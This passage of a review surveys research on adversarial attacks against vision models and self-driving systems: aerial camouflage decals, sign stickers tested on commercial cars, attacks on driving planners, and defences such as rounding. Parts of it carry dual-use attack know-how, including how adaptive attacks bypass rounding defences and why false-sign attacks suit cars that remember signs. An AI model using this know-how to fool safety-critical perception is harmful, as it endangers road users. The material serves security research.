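|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3-R101 | Segmentation | 76.8% | 17.3% | 59.6 |
| SegFormer-B0 | Segmentation | 12.7% | 0.1% | 12.7 |
| CLIPSeg, asked for "a car" | Segmentation from a text prompt | 43.3% | 32.6% | 10.6 |
| YOLOv8n | Detector | 4.1% | 3.7% | 0.5 |
| FCOS | Detector | 5.3% | 4.9% | 0.4 |
| RetinaNet | Detector | 5.1% | 3.4% | 1.7 |
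| Faster R-CNN | Detector | 2.9% | 1.1% | 1.8 |

For FCOS, the ordinary marking accounts for nine-tenths of the apparent success. Shrestha and colleagues put the share between half and nine-tenths for all four detectors, though by their own figures it is little more than a third for Faster R-CNN. The controls explain much less of the effect on most segmentation models. DeepLabv3's high rate covers only the 27% of vehicles that the model found to begin with.

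The measured effect of the optimised pattern depends on the control. Against SegFormer-B0, the decal with the optimised pattern succeeded 12.7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the cargo marking and 8.2% for a plain grey square of the same size. The pattern's advantage is therefore 12.6 points over the marking but only 4.5 points over the square. Most of the vehicle pixels that the decal removed from the model's outline also lay directly underneath it. These made up 11.1% of the visible vehicle, compared with 1.9% for the pixels removed elsewhere.

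### Measured inks and a single decal for every view

Shrestha and colleagues also checked which colours their printer could produce. They printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours, then compared the results with the colours they had requested. The typical difference was 14.4 on a standard scale where people begin to notice differences at around 1, and the printed colours were on average 46% less vivid. They then optimised two decals with identical settings except for the palette. One could use evenly spaced digital colours, and the other could use only colours that the printer had produced. They repeated each optimisation three times.

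In simulation, restricting the colours strengthened the attack against some models and weakened it against others. The average success rate rose from 65.5% to 77.5% against DeepLabv3, and it also rose clearly against two other segmentation models. It fell from 55.3% to 43.4% against CLIPSeg and from 6.2% to 4.4% against YOLOv8n. The researchers suspected that duller colours or a smaller palette had helped by steering the optimiser towards patterns that survive at a distance, but tests with eleven more decals supported neither idea. Three random palettes with the same number of colours and nearly the same vividness gave success rates of 3.5%, 11.3% and 13.6% against SegFormer-B0, so the particular hues seem to matter, though nobody has yet explained why.

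The colour errors found by Biton and colleagues can spoil a pattern that relies on colours the printer cannot produce, but these results suggest that an attacker who measures the printer first may lose little of the effect.

The effect weakened more when one decal had to work for all vehicles, heights and positions. When a decal was fitted to a single picture, using only printable colours, the pixels it removed outside its own edges made up 26.2% of the vehicle on average. For the general decal, the share was 3.0% in the same 24 pictures. In views from almost directly above, the general decal's success rate against SegFormer-B0 also fell with height, from 69.1% below 30 m to 3.6% above 50 m.

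### A physical test with no successes

For the physical test, Shrestha and colleagues put printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and took 24 pairs of photographs, each pair showing a vehicle with and without the decal. A small model close to the camera fills as much of the picture as a real vehicle far below a drone, so they could convert each camera distance into an equivalent drone height. In 21 pairs, this height was within the range used in the simulations, and RetinaNet still detected the vehicle with the decal in all 21.

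All 21 attempts with the printed decal failed, but the true success rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance that every attempt fails is (1 − p)²¹, which is 5% when p is 0.133. The researchers therefore give 0.133 as an upper bound with 95% confidence and compare it with a simulated rate of 0.121. If the true rate were 0.121, all 21 attempts would still fail about 7% of the time, so these results don't establish that the decal works less well in print than in simulation.

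The evidence is weaker than the bound suggests. The 21 pairs come from only seven camera poses, and photographs from the same pose are likely to succeed or fail together. Counting each pose as a single attempt raises the bound to about 35%. Even in simulation, the decal succeeded against RetinaNet only 5.1% of the time over all viewing angles. At that rate, 21 attempts in a row would all fail about a third of the time.

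The larger simulated effects, on segmentation models, remain untested outside simulation. Shrestha and colleagues tried to test them, but the segmentation model outlined the vehicle well enough in only 5 of the 24 photographs without a decal. The decal did succeed once against RetinaNet, in a photograph equivalent to a height below the simulated range. They left that result out of the bound because of the height, though it fits the simulated finding that the decal works best from low down.

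Other aerial studies disagree. According to Shrestha and colleagues, *Empirical evaluation of physical adversarial patch attacks against overhead object detection models* (Hartnett et al., 2022) found printed patches much harder to use from above than in settings studied earlier. *Digital-to-physical transfer of adversarial patches for aerial vehicle detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reported a large gap between digital and physical results. But *Physical adversarial attacks on an aerial imagery object detector* (Du et al., 2022) reported that the attack carried over when patches were installed on and near cars. Shrestha and colleagues think a real gap between digital and physical results is plausible, but estimate that it would take about a hundred pairs of photographs to distinguish a 12% success rate from zero.

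## From a fooled detector to a changed driving decision

In most of the experiments so far, an attack succeeds if the detector makes a mistake. Before a car brakes or steers, however, other software combines the detection with earlier frames, other sensors and a plan for the road ahead, and this may correct the mistake or make it worse. Zhu and colleagues put their patches on trucks in CARLA, a driving simulator, but scored only a detector's output on the resulting images, so their test cannot show whether a car would have driven differently.

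*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) raised this problem for attacks that hide stop signs and pedestrians, and proposed running the full driving system and measuring outcomes such as collisions. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, cite research in which attacks that made a detector miss its target more than 70% of the time still failed to affect the system as a whole.

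### The stages after detection

In a modular driving system, separate programs handle the steps between detection and movement. A tracker links detections from successive frames into one object with a position and a speed. It keeps the object for a short time after the detector loses it, so a pattern that hides a pedestrian in a few scattered frames may have no effect. For the same reason, a false object can persist for a while once the tracker has registered it.

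Fusion combines the camera with other sensors, usually LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tests how much this helps in Baidu Apollo, an industrial driving system. The researchers simulated sensor faults rather than attacks, using 100 traffic scenarios for each fault, and counted a safety violation only if the same car drove safely without the fault. A tilted camera caused 0.6 violations on average and mist on the lens caused 0.2, because LiDAR still supplied the positions of nearby objects. A broken lens caused 34.2, and a tilted LiDAR caused 95. A search program looked for harmful versions of each fault, so these figures are closer to worst cases than to everyday rates. More than 60% of the violations also occurred when the researchers repeated them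 with a real vehicle.

LiDAR cannot correct a camera's errors about colour. A reddish tint in the camera image made Apollo mistake a green light for a red one and stop, and a yellowish tint made it drive through a yellow light. LiDAR should also be of little help against a pattern printed on a road sign, since laser pulses can confirm that a panel is beside the road but reveal little about what is on it.

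The planner then chooses a path and a speed. An error may have no effect at this stage, for instance if the car has to stop for traffic anyway. But even a small error can have a large effect if it changes which of two nearly equal options the planner picks, because they may lead to very different paths. The controller then turns the path into steering and pedal commands. On the small research cars used by Nguyen and colleagues, the software keeps steering commands within fixed bounds and limits how quickly they can change. A single extreme prediction therefore moves the wheels only a little, but these limits don't remove a steady bias in one direction.

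Each driving decision affects what the car's sensors record next. A car that slows down for a false sign records it for longer, and a car that drifts sideways records the road from an angle that may be rare in its training data. An error can therefore shrink or grow over the following seconds even if the attacker does nothing more.

### Sign recognition in four commercial cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published attacks on four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They list five possible models, from Tesla, Toyota, Nissan, Mazda and Hyundai, but do not say which four they tested because of an agreement with the manufacturers. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits, and one recognised both, so there were five functions to attack.

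The researchers chose three attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, that had already fooled unfamiliar detectors in physical tests. RP2 was used to make the stop-sign stickers of Eykholt and colleagues, while SIB dates from 2019 and FTE from 2022. None had public code, so the researchers rebuilt them with advice from the original authors. They designed each attack once against the detector YOLOv5 and once against Faster R-CNN, hoping the patterns would transfer to the cars' unknown models. Three attacks, two surrogate models and five functions give 30 combinations.

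For each combination, they drove towards the sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. Every car displayed every unaltered sign.

| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations in which the car missed the sign |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
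| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

FTE, the attack with the best published record, never worked, although it was reported to have fooled a commercial car. The rebuilt version fooled its own surrogate model 98.7% of the time, against 98.8% in the original paper, so poor reproduction is an unlikely explanation. But the two columns measure different things, since the original papers mostly averaged over single frames, whereas here an attack succeeded only if the car missed the sign during its whole approach.

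Both successes were against the stop-sign function of the car that recognised both kinds of sign. One RP2 pattern and one SIB pattern hid the sign from it in all three runs, while the other four patterns had no effect. No attack worked on the same car's speed-limit function. Wang and colleagues do not know why the stop-sign function was so vulnerable. They suggest that the manufacturer may have tuned it to avoid false alarms or that it may use an older model.

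Three runs are too few to determine the success rate of any one combination. At 95% confidence, a pattern that succeeds in all three could have a true success rate as low as 37%, and one that fails in all three could have a rate as high as 63%. The 84 failures across the other 28 combinations are much stronger evidence that these attacks seldom work on such cars. It is less clear how far this extends to other cars. The researchers estimate that their results cover at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but that figure counts every car sold by the five brands, and for four of those brands they tested only one model.

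A missing symbol on the dashboard is also not in itself a driving error. The driver may still see the sign, and the tests did not measure whether any car would have braked.

### How a memory for signs changes the odds

Wang and colleagues investigated the low success rate and found that some cars keep a detected sign in memory after it is out of view. They parked each car, showed a sign for one or three seconds, hid it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. In every run, three of the four cars still treated the sign as present after 60 seconds and dropped it only after passing its position. An ordinary tracker typically drops an object within about three seconds.

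This memory makes it harder to hide a sign, because a single detection is enough to defeat the attack. It makes it easier to create a false sign, because a single false detection is enough for success. Suppose the car has m separate chances to detect a sign, hiding works with probability p at each, and a false sign appears with probability q at each. If the chances are independent:

- Hiding succeeds throughout with probability pᵐ.
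- A false sign appears at least once with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᵐ.

A hiding attack with a 90% chance of success on each frame succeeds on all 20 frames 0.9²⁰ of the time, or about 12%. An attack with only a 10% chance of creating a false sign on each frame creates at least one in 20 frames 1 − 0.9²⁰ of the time, or about 88%. By the usual frame-by-frame measure, the hiding attack would look nine times as successful.

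Real frames are not independent. A car travelling at 25 mph with a camera that takes 20 frames a second moves only 56 cm between frames, so the sign has almost the same size, angle and lighting in consecutive frames. If a pattern fools the detector in one frame, it will probably fool it in the next. The table shows what happens to the same 20 chances if some of them always succeed or fail together.

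| How the 20 chances behave | Hiding works throughout (90% each) | False sign appears (10% each) |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 12% | 88% |
| Five groups of four, each sharing one outcome | 59% | 41% |
| All sharing one outcome | 90% | 10% |

The success rate also changes with distance. A hiding attack that always works beyond 10 m and never works closer than that will fail on every approach, however good its average is. Wang and colleagues allow for this by measuring the success rate fᵢ separately in each of n stretches of road and multiplying the results:

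success over the approach = product over i of fᵢ^(d / (n·v·t))

Here d is the distance at which the detector normally first sees the sign, v is the car's speed, and t is the time the car needs to memorise a sign. The car has d/(v·t) chances to memorise the sign. At 25 mph over 30 m, that is about 3 chances if t is one second and about 54 if t is a twentieth of a second. The researchers did not know the true value of t, so they averaged over this range and over three speeds.

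They applied the formula to printed stop signs photographed outdoors, starting with detectors whose parameters the attacker knew:

| Hiding attack | Average success per frame | Worst five-metre stretch | Estimated success over the approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 10.0% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 3.1% | 5.2% |

RP2 worked almost perfectly from 20 to 30 m, but that does not help the attacker if the car reads the sign at 7 m. Against six unfamiliar detectors, the three attacks had an average success rate of 39.1% per frame and an estimated 12.6% over the approach. The formula behind that estimate still treats the chances of success as independent of one another, so it probably underestimates the success of hiding attacks and overestimates that of false-sign attacks.

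SIB can also create a false stop sign. When the attacker knew the detector, this version's per-frame success rate was only about a third of the hiding version's, but its estimated success rate over a whole approach was higher, at 87.6% compared with 45.1%. Against unfamiliar detectors, the whole-approach estimates were 64.2% for the false sign and 12.4% for hiding. This suggests that false signs are the greater danger for a car that remembers the signs it has detected, but the researchers did not test false signs on the commercial cars.

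Memory cannot fully explain the 28 failures, because the one car that showed no memory still resisted all six stop-sign patterns, and the car that was fooled had a memory. Wang and colleagues call memory "one potential major factor". Another likely factor is that the patterns did not transfer to the cars' detectors.

### Tests in which the car reacts

An open-loop test feeds recorded images to a driving system and compares its plan with what the human driver did. *CriticalScenes* (2026) points out that this leaves out the feedback between the system's actions and the scene. In a closed-loop test, the system's output controls the car, and the next image depends on where the car has gone.

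Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Dynamic Deception*, using CARLA. They wanted pedestrians' shirts to make a car stop for a nonexistent stop sign. They hid an adversarial patch, designed against YOLOv5, in a picture of a red camellia, a flower that looks a little like a stop sign. They attacked Simlingo, a driving agent that uses a language model to interpret the camera image. It was the only one of 27 available agents that reliably stopped for stop signs and drove on without them.

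Because one shirt is much smaller than a road sign, the researchers also split the picture between two pedestrians, placed so that the halves lined up from the car's viewpoint. In some runs the pedestrians stood still, and in others they walked beside the road at about the car's speed. The table gives the number of runs out of ten in which the car stopped completely and reported a stop sign.

| Shirts | One pedestrian, standing | One pedestrian, walking | Two pedestrians, standing | Two pedestrians, walking |
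|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Flower without the patch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Flower with the patch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

A single pedestrian never stopped the car, although the agent reported more stop signs when the pedestrian wore the flower. Walking kept the picture in view longer. The researchers think the repeated detections slowed the car before it reached the junction, which made a full stop more likely.

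The results are weaker evidence about the patch itself. The plain flower stopped the car three times and ordinary shirts once, and with ten runs each, a difference between three and five could easily be chance. When only one of the two pedestrians wore half the picture, the car stopped equally often with and without the patch. The patch had raised the success rate on YOLOv5 from 0.66% to 32.57%, but it may not have transferred to Simlingo, and the red flower and the two people may have caused most of the stops.

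In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) attacked the camera images of two other CARLA agents, Transfuser and Interfuser, but left their other sensors alone. One attack imitates the blur that sound waves can cause by disturbing a camera's stabiliser. Another adds small pixel changes that make detectors report nonexistent objects. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.6 for hitting another vehicle.

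| Attack | Frames attacked | Transfuser's score | Interfuser's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Blur | All | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Blur | 1 in 4 | 18 | 26.1 |
| Blur | 1 in 11 | 36 | 70 |
| False objects, ε = 4 | All | 23.4 | 70 |
| False objects, ε = 4 | 1 in 4 | 1.1 | 70 |
| False objects, ε = 4 | 1 in 11 | 60 | 42 |

Attacking one frame in eleven, or about two a second, was enough to cause collisions or other offences, so the agents did not reliably correct for brief errors. But attacking more frames did not always do more harm. The false objects harmed Transfuser's driving most when they appeared in a quarter of the frames, perhaps because of where they happened to fall in the scene. In some runs with a third attack, electromagnetic interference, Interfuser scored a perfect 100, which was higher than its score without any attack.

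All the scores come from a single 1,130 m route, with one score for each setting, so much of this irregularity may be chance. The collapse under continuous blur is too large to be chance, but the blur is plainly visible. Interfuser generally lost less than Transfuser, which Sahu and colleagues attribute to a safety controller that restricts Interfuser's actions. Even without an attack, the controller made Interfuser drive so cautiously that it ran out of time after 74% of the route.

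### Model errors and driving failures on a real road

A car may perform better or worse in a simulator than on a street. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) used a full-size Volkswagen Passat to study 72 disturbances to camera images and LiDAR data, such as rain, noise and missing laser beams. They applied the disturbances while the car was moving, except those that took too long to compute. No attacker optimised these disturbances, so they are not adversarial perturbations, but the tests show how well errors measured on recordings predict failures on the road.

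The car drove itself at 20 km/h along a public street with parked vehicles and no lane markings. One system used a single network to turn each camera image into a steering angle. The other was modular and found obstacles with LiDAR before planning a path. In the table, steering error is the average squared difference from the network's normal output. Steering error and the share of detections are both averaged over all the strengths tested on recordings.

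| Disturbance | System | Effect on recorded data | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raindrops | Camera | Steering error 0.80 | Finished at the highest strength |
| High-pass filter | Camera | Steering error 0.10 | Collision after 96% of the route at the highest strength |
| Random loss of points | LiDAR | Kept 74% of detections | Finished at the highest strength |
| Impulse noise | LiDAR | Kept 96% of detections | Failed at all three strengths |

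The prediction therefore failed in both directions. Over all matched tests, the rank correlation with the failure rate was 0.56 for steering error and 0.40 for lost LiDAR detections, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. None of the five camera disturbances that looked worst on the recordings were among the five worst on the road. The car seems to have made only one run at each strength, so chance will have weakened these correlations somewhat.

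The kind of error matters as well as the amount. In the LiDAR runs that finished, the software still detected at least 94% of vehicles within 5 m on average. But it sometimes lost parked vehicles for a moment, and the researchers believe that this kept the planner from settling on a stable path. An average over frames doesn't show whether the misses were scattered harmlessly or came at the moment when the car had to turn.

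Training on disturbed images helped the camera system. On a wet road, with mud or raindrops on the windscreen, and in glaring sun, the retrained network completed all 12 runs, while the original completed one. The researchers trained both networks on the same street and did not test either against an optimised attack.

### Planners that choose from a fixed set of paths

Many newer systems are end-to-end planners, which replace most of the separate stages with one network that turns camera images into a path. In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) attacked four of these planners. Each has a fixed set of up to 16,384 candidate paths. The network turns the images into a map-like description of the surroundings, scores every candidate against it and picks the one with the highest score. If a safe path scores only slightly higher than a dangerous one, a small change to the image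 can reverse their order.

The attack, called DERAIL, uses PGD with a budget of 8/255 to perturb only the front camera's images, and assumes that the attacker knows the planner's parameters. It does not change the speed and acceleration readings that the planner also receives. DERAIL pushes the planner to choose a path on which the car drives ahead regardless of traffic, leaves the lane or brakes suddenly, rather than trying to damage the network's perception in general.

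That choice of goal made a large difference. On the planner DiffusionDrive, DERAIL raised the collision rate from 1.0% to 38.4%. An attack with the same budget that instead increased the model's training loss raised the collision rate to 21.0%. A third attack disrupted the network's internal description of the image as much as possible, yet the collision rate stayed at 1.0%, which shows that a planner can still produce a safe path when that description is badly wrong.

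The researchers also designed one patch per planner to work across many recorded drives. They digitally pasted each patch onto other vehicles, scaled to half the vehicle's bounding box, and compared it with a random pattern.

| Planner | Collisions, no attack | Collisions, pixel attack | Collisions, no patch | Collisions, random patch | Collisions, optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 2.2% | 13.6% |
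| GTRS-DP | 11.3% | 50.7% | 9.3% | 9.2% | 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5% | 45.0% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9% | 25.8% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |

The rates without an attack differ between the two experiments, so the increases are a better comparison than the totals. The pixel attack added 18 to 39 percentage points, and the patch, which had to work in every image, added 1 to 12. Nobody printed these patches, and a printed version would probably do worse, given the losses reported in the previous section.

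Bouzidi and colleagues also report a 100% attack success rate for the pixel attack on all four planners, but their measure of success is loose. By that measure, the random patch succeeded 42% to 55% of the time, though it hardly changed the collision rate. The collision rates come from NAVSIM, a benchmark that checks each planned path against recorded traffic, which does not react to the car. The planner also cannot observe the result of a mistake and correct its path, so a closed-loop test could produce more or fewer collisions.

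None of the four planners checks the path it selects with a separate safety filter, and Bouzidi and colleagues recommend considering one. GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense already give each candidate a learned score for collision risk, but they compute it from the same camera features that the attack corrupts, and their collision rates still rose to 45.0% and 25.8%. A filter would probably need information from another source, such as LiDAR, to catch a dangerous path that looks safe based on the camera features.

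## Whether fewer or coarser inputs remove the weakness

Many systems read far less data than a photograph contains. A controller that balances a pendulum may receive only four numbers, and an engineer can round each one before the controller uses it. Having fewer inputs weakens an attack, because each input has to change more to produce the same effect. Rounding blocks some changes but enlarges others. It also disables the gradients that researchers use to search for attacks, so it can look more protective than it is.

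### Why the number of inputs matters

In the earlier linear example, every weight had a size of 0.1, so the attacker's effect on the score grew in proportion to the number of inputs, n. In practice, engineers start training with smaller weights when there are more inputs, because the score would otherwise grow with n. Suppose the inputs have a typical size of 1, and the weights have random signs and a size of 1/√n:

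- The score has a typical size of √n × 1/√n = 1, whatever n is.
- Changing every input by ε in a random direction moves the score by about √n × ε/√n = ε.
- Changing every input by ε in the direction that raises the score moves it by n × ε/√n = ε√n.

The table compares ten inputs with a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

| Inputs | Effect of random changes of 0.01 | Effect of aligned changes of 0.01 | Aligned change needed to move the score by 1 |
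|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| 150,528 | 0.01 | 3.88 | 0.0026 |

The attacker needs to change each pixel of the image by less than one brightness step, but must change each of the ten inputs by about a third of its typical size, which may also change the correct answer.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues proved in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2019) that the same square-root growth holds for many deep networks, almost regardless of how the layers are arranged. The proof covers only untrained networks, whose weights are random and independent. It also excludes residual networks, a common design in which some connections skip layers.

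To test the rule on trained networks, the researchers enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to as many as 256 by copying each pixel, and trained networks with the same number of parameters on each size. The largest images contain 64 times as many numbers as the originals, so under the rule the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries should be eight times as large. The sum grew in proportion to √n, and the networks became more vulnerable, although they were equally accurate at every size. Training had reduced the gradients on the training images but not on new ones. The researchers suggest that networks may revert to their untrained behaviour on images unlike those they were trained on.

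### Why counting pixels can mislead

Copying pixels adds no information to an image. A classifier could average each block of 64 copies to recover the original, and an attacker who changed every copy by ε would move that average by only ε. The extra inputs would then not help the attacker. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs are also similar, though not identical, so a photograph contains fewer than 150,528 separate facts.

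Simon-Gabriel and colleagues accept this point and conclude that the weakness comes from the classifiers, not the images. Their results with adversarial training support this. When they trained with strong enough PGD attacks, the effect of image size disappeared, as if the network had first shrunk each picture to its original size. Accuracy began to fall at about the same attack strength.

Shrinking real photographs works less well than this training. On about 80,000 ImageNet pictures in 12 classes, PGD-trained networks balanced accuracy and robustness better with full 256-pixel images than with smaller versions, presumably because shrinking removes useful detail.

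Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, varied the amount of real detail by shrinking large pictures to between 64 and 400 pixels a side. They trained 192 networks and searched for the smallest L2 change that fooled each one. The table shows the change needed to fool the most robust network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. Figures are root-mean-square changes per pixel value, converted to steps of brightness.

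| Pictures | 64 pixels a side | 400 pixels a side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 4.5 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Vegetable seeds | 6.6 | 1.7 | 3.9 |
| AI-generated images, sorted by the program that made them | 2.15 | 0.45 | 4.8 |

The larger pictures, which contain 39 times as many numbers, were easier to attack in every case, but by less than the factor of 6.2 that the square-root rule predicts. Attacks could also force a particular wrong answer at every size, though this took on average two to four times the mean squared change of an untargeted attack.

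Input length cannot be the whole explanation. One of the four network designs uses CLIP, which resizes every picture to 224 by 224 pixels, so its input is always 150,528 numbers. Without a defence, the mean squared change needed to fool this design still fell by a factor of 6.5 to 26 as the original pictures grew.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that each class of pictures occupies only a tiny part of the input space, and that this part shrinks at least exponentially as the number of inputs grows. These pictures therefore do not meet the assumptions of a geometric theory, which holds that almost every point lies close to a boundary between classes when data fill a high-dimensional space fairly evenly. So the theory does not settle whether fewer inputs would remove the weakness, and the researchers leave the cause open.

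Very small inputs are not always safer. In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019) resized three sets of small images and found that robustness generally fell as the images grew. But robustness was also poor for the smallest images under every attack except one. They suspect that the networks overfitted, learning quirks of the training images that do not hold for new ones.

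Even a system with four inputs can fail badly. Luu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Perturbed States for Transformed Input-robust Reinforcement Learning*, attacked a simulated pendulum controller that scored 1,000 without interference. Random changes of up to 0.3 in each input reduced its score to 916, while one of the optimised attacks reduced it to 89. In the linear calculation, four aligned changes have only twice the effect of four random ones. The optimised attack had a much larger effect than that, perhaps because training gave some inputs a large influence and because the attacker can interfere at every step. The limit of 0.3 is also far larger than the 8/255, or about 0.03, that is common for colour images.

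### When the attacker reaches only some of the inputs

An attacker may also control only a few of a system's many inputs. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues, 2023) tested this on image classifiers by letting PGD change only a random fraction of the pixel values in each image. Under an L∞ limit, success depended almost entirely on the perturbation budget multiplied by that fraction, so an attacker who controls a tenth of the values needs ten times the budget of one who controls them all. Under an L2 limit, success depended on the budget multiplied by the square root of the fraction, so the same attacker needs about 3.2 times the budget.

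For an ImageNet classifier, attack success fell sharply only when the attacker could change less than about 10% of the inputs, which is still about 15,000 numbers. These inputs were chosen at random, and an attacker who could pick the most influential ones would do better.

The L∞ rule follows from the linear calculation, because an attacker who controls a tenth of the inputs can use only about a tenth of the total weight. By the same calculation, rebuilding the system with a tenth of the inputs would protect it less than keeping the other nine tenths out of the attacker's reach. The remaining weights would typically be √10 times larger, so the attacker's effect would fall by a factor of about 3.2 rather than about 10.

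### What rounding does to an attack

Suppose a system divides the range of each input into bins 0.2 wide and replaces every value with the middle of its bin, so any value between 0.4 and 0.6 becomes 0.5. An attacker who can change each input by up to 0.05 can't change the rounded value of 0.48. But he can lower 0.42 to 0.39, which the system rounds to 0.3 instead of 0.5. The rounded value has moved by 0.2, four times the attacker's limit.

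The attacker can push a value into another bin if it lies within 0.05 of either edge of its bin. These two strips cover half of each bin, so the attacker can push half of all values if they are evenly spread. With ten inputs, the chance that the attacker cannot push any of them is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%.

An attacker usually wants each input to move in one particular direction, and only a quarter of the values are close enough to the bin edge on that side to cross it. Each input therefore moves by 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 on average, the same as without rounding. For a linear score and evenly spread values, rounding does not reduce the average effect and only makes it less predictable. With ten inputs, the attacker cannot make any useful change 5.6% of the time, while with thousands of inputs the total effect stays close to its average. Rounding helps more if most values lie near the middle of their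 bins.

### Rounded images

Panda, Chakraborty and Roy (2019), in *Discretization based Solutions for Secure Machine Learning against Adversarial Attacks*, reported much larger gains. They reduced the 256 brightness levels of each colour to as few as four, trained networks on the rounded images and attacked the networks with FGSM. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Brightness levels | Bin width in steps | No attack | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 | ε = 32/255 |
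|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1 | 86.5% | 61.1% | 55.2% | 47.1% |
| 16 | 16 | 81.1% | 53.8% | 45.1% | 37.3% |
| 4 | 64 | 82.0% | 79.1% | 79.3% | 39.6% |

Sixteen levels gave no protection. Four levels almost eliminated the attack's effect at the two smaller budgets, but not at the largest. This is surprising because doubling the budget should have done more damage. If values are evenly spread, a change of 8 steps should push an eighth of them into the next bin in the intended direction, and a change of 16 steps should push a quarter.

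The pattern would make sense if the researchers had attacked images that they had already rounded. Every value would then start in the middle of its bin, 32 steps from the edge, and only the largest budget could move it into another bin. The results for handwritten digits fit this explanation too. With four levels, the middle of a bin is about 0.125 from the edge, and accuracy fell from 97.4% at a budget of 0.1 to 35.4% at 0.2. Values from a real camera would not start in the middle of their bins, so the protection would probably be weaker.

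FGSM is also a weak test because it takes only one step. Panda and colleagues say that withstanding multi-step attacks requires adversarial training.

*Dithering Defense* (2026) also reports that only drastic rounding helps. It combines rounding with dithering, which spreads each pixel's rounding error over its neighbours. Rounding to three levels restored the correct answer in all six example images, with more than 83% confidence. Six levels disrupted the perturbation only partly, and fine rounding gave no meaningful protection. This sample is too small to establish a success rate. The useful range also appears narrow, because the network needs some of the detail that rounding removes.

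### Hidden gradients

Rounding also interferes with the tests. A small change to the input within a bin does not change the output, so the gradient is zero. An attack that relies on the gradient then has no direction to follow and fails, even if moving a few values into another bin would fool the network.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found this problem, which they called "obfuscated gradients", in seven of the nine defences they examined, and developed ways around it. All nine came from a leading machine-learning conference and claimed white-box security without a mathematical guarantee. Some defences make the gradient wrong or nonexistent, as rounding does. Others make it random, or repeat a computation so many times that the gradient vanishes or grows out of control, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains.

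An attacker can get around rounding by applying it when computing the output but ignoring it when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is approximate, but the attacker can still use it to choose which way to push each value. Researchers call an attack that takes the defence into account an adaptive attack.

JPEG compression, which also rounds numbers, can undo many perturbations made without accounting for it, as in the camera experiments, yet fail to stop those designed to survive it. According to *Keep It Real* (2025), one group presented JPEG as a very effective defence, and another then bypassed it entirely by building a version with a usable gradient.

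*Keep It Real* also tested compression methods based on neural networks, and some held up better. One that strongly hid its gradients was vulnerable to adaptive attacks, but two designed to produce realistic images lost only a little accuracy.

There are warning signs of hidden gradients, but no conclusive test. An attacker with white-box access can do everything a black-box attacker can, so if black-box attacks succeed where white-box attacks fail, the defence is probably hiding its gradients, as *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) points out. Researchers often use a checklist of five such signs. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the checklist misses some cases, so a defence can pass it and still seem robust because its gradients are hidden.

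### Rounded inputs for control agents

Luu and colleagues tested two forms of rounding on five simulated control tasks, including the pendulum. One rounded each input to evenly spaced bins. The other, vector quantization, replaced the whole list of inputs with the most similar of 100,000 to 500,000 stored lists. The researchers trained the agents with these defences in place and tested them against attackers who took the rounding into account and attackers who did not.

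The table shows average scores under the strongest attack, in which another network learns by trial and error how to perturb the inputs. Higher scores are better, including for Reacher, where all scores are negative.

| Task (number of inputs) | Budget in bin widths | No attack, no defence | Attack, no defence | Bins, unaware attacker | Bins, aware attacker | Vector quantization, aware attacker |
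|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (4) | 6 | 1,000 | 188 | 789 | 223 | 597 |
| Hopper (11) | 0.5 | 3,476 | 1,028 | 1,774 | 1,521 | 2,634 |
| Reacher (11) | 2.5 | −3.7 | −21.4 | −17.3 | −19.9 | −14.9 |
| Walker2d (17) | 0.5 | 6,242 | 1,782 | 5,968 | 4,019 | 5,193 |
| Ant (111) | 3 | 6,859 | −962 | 899 | 719 | 4,103 |

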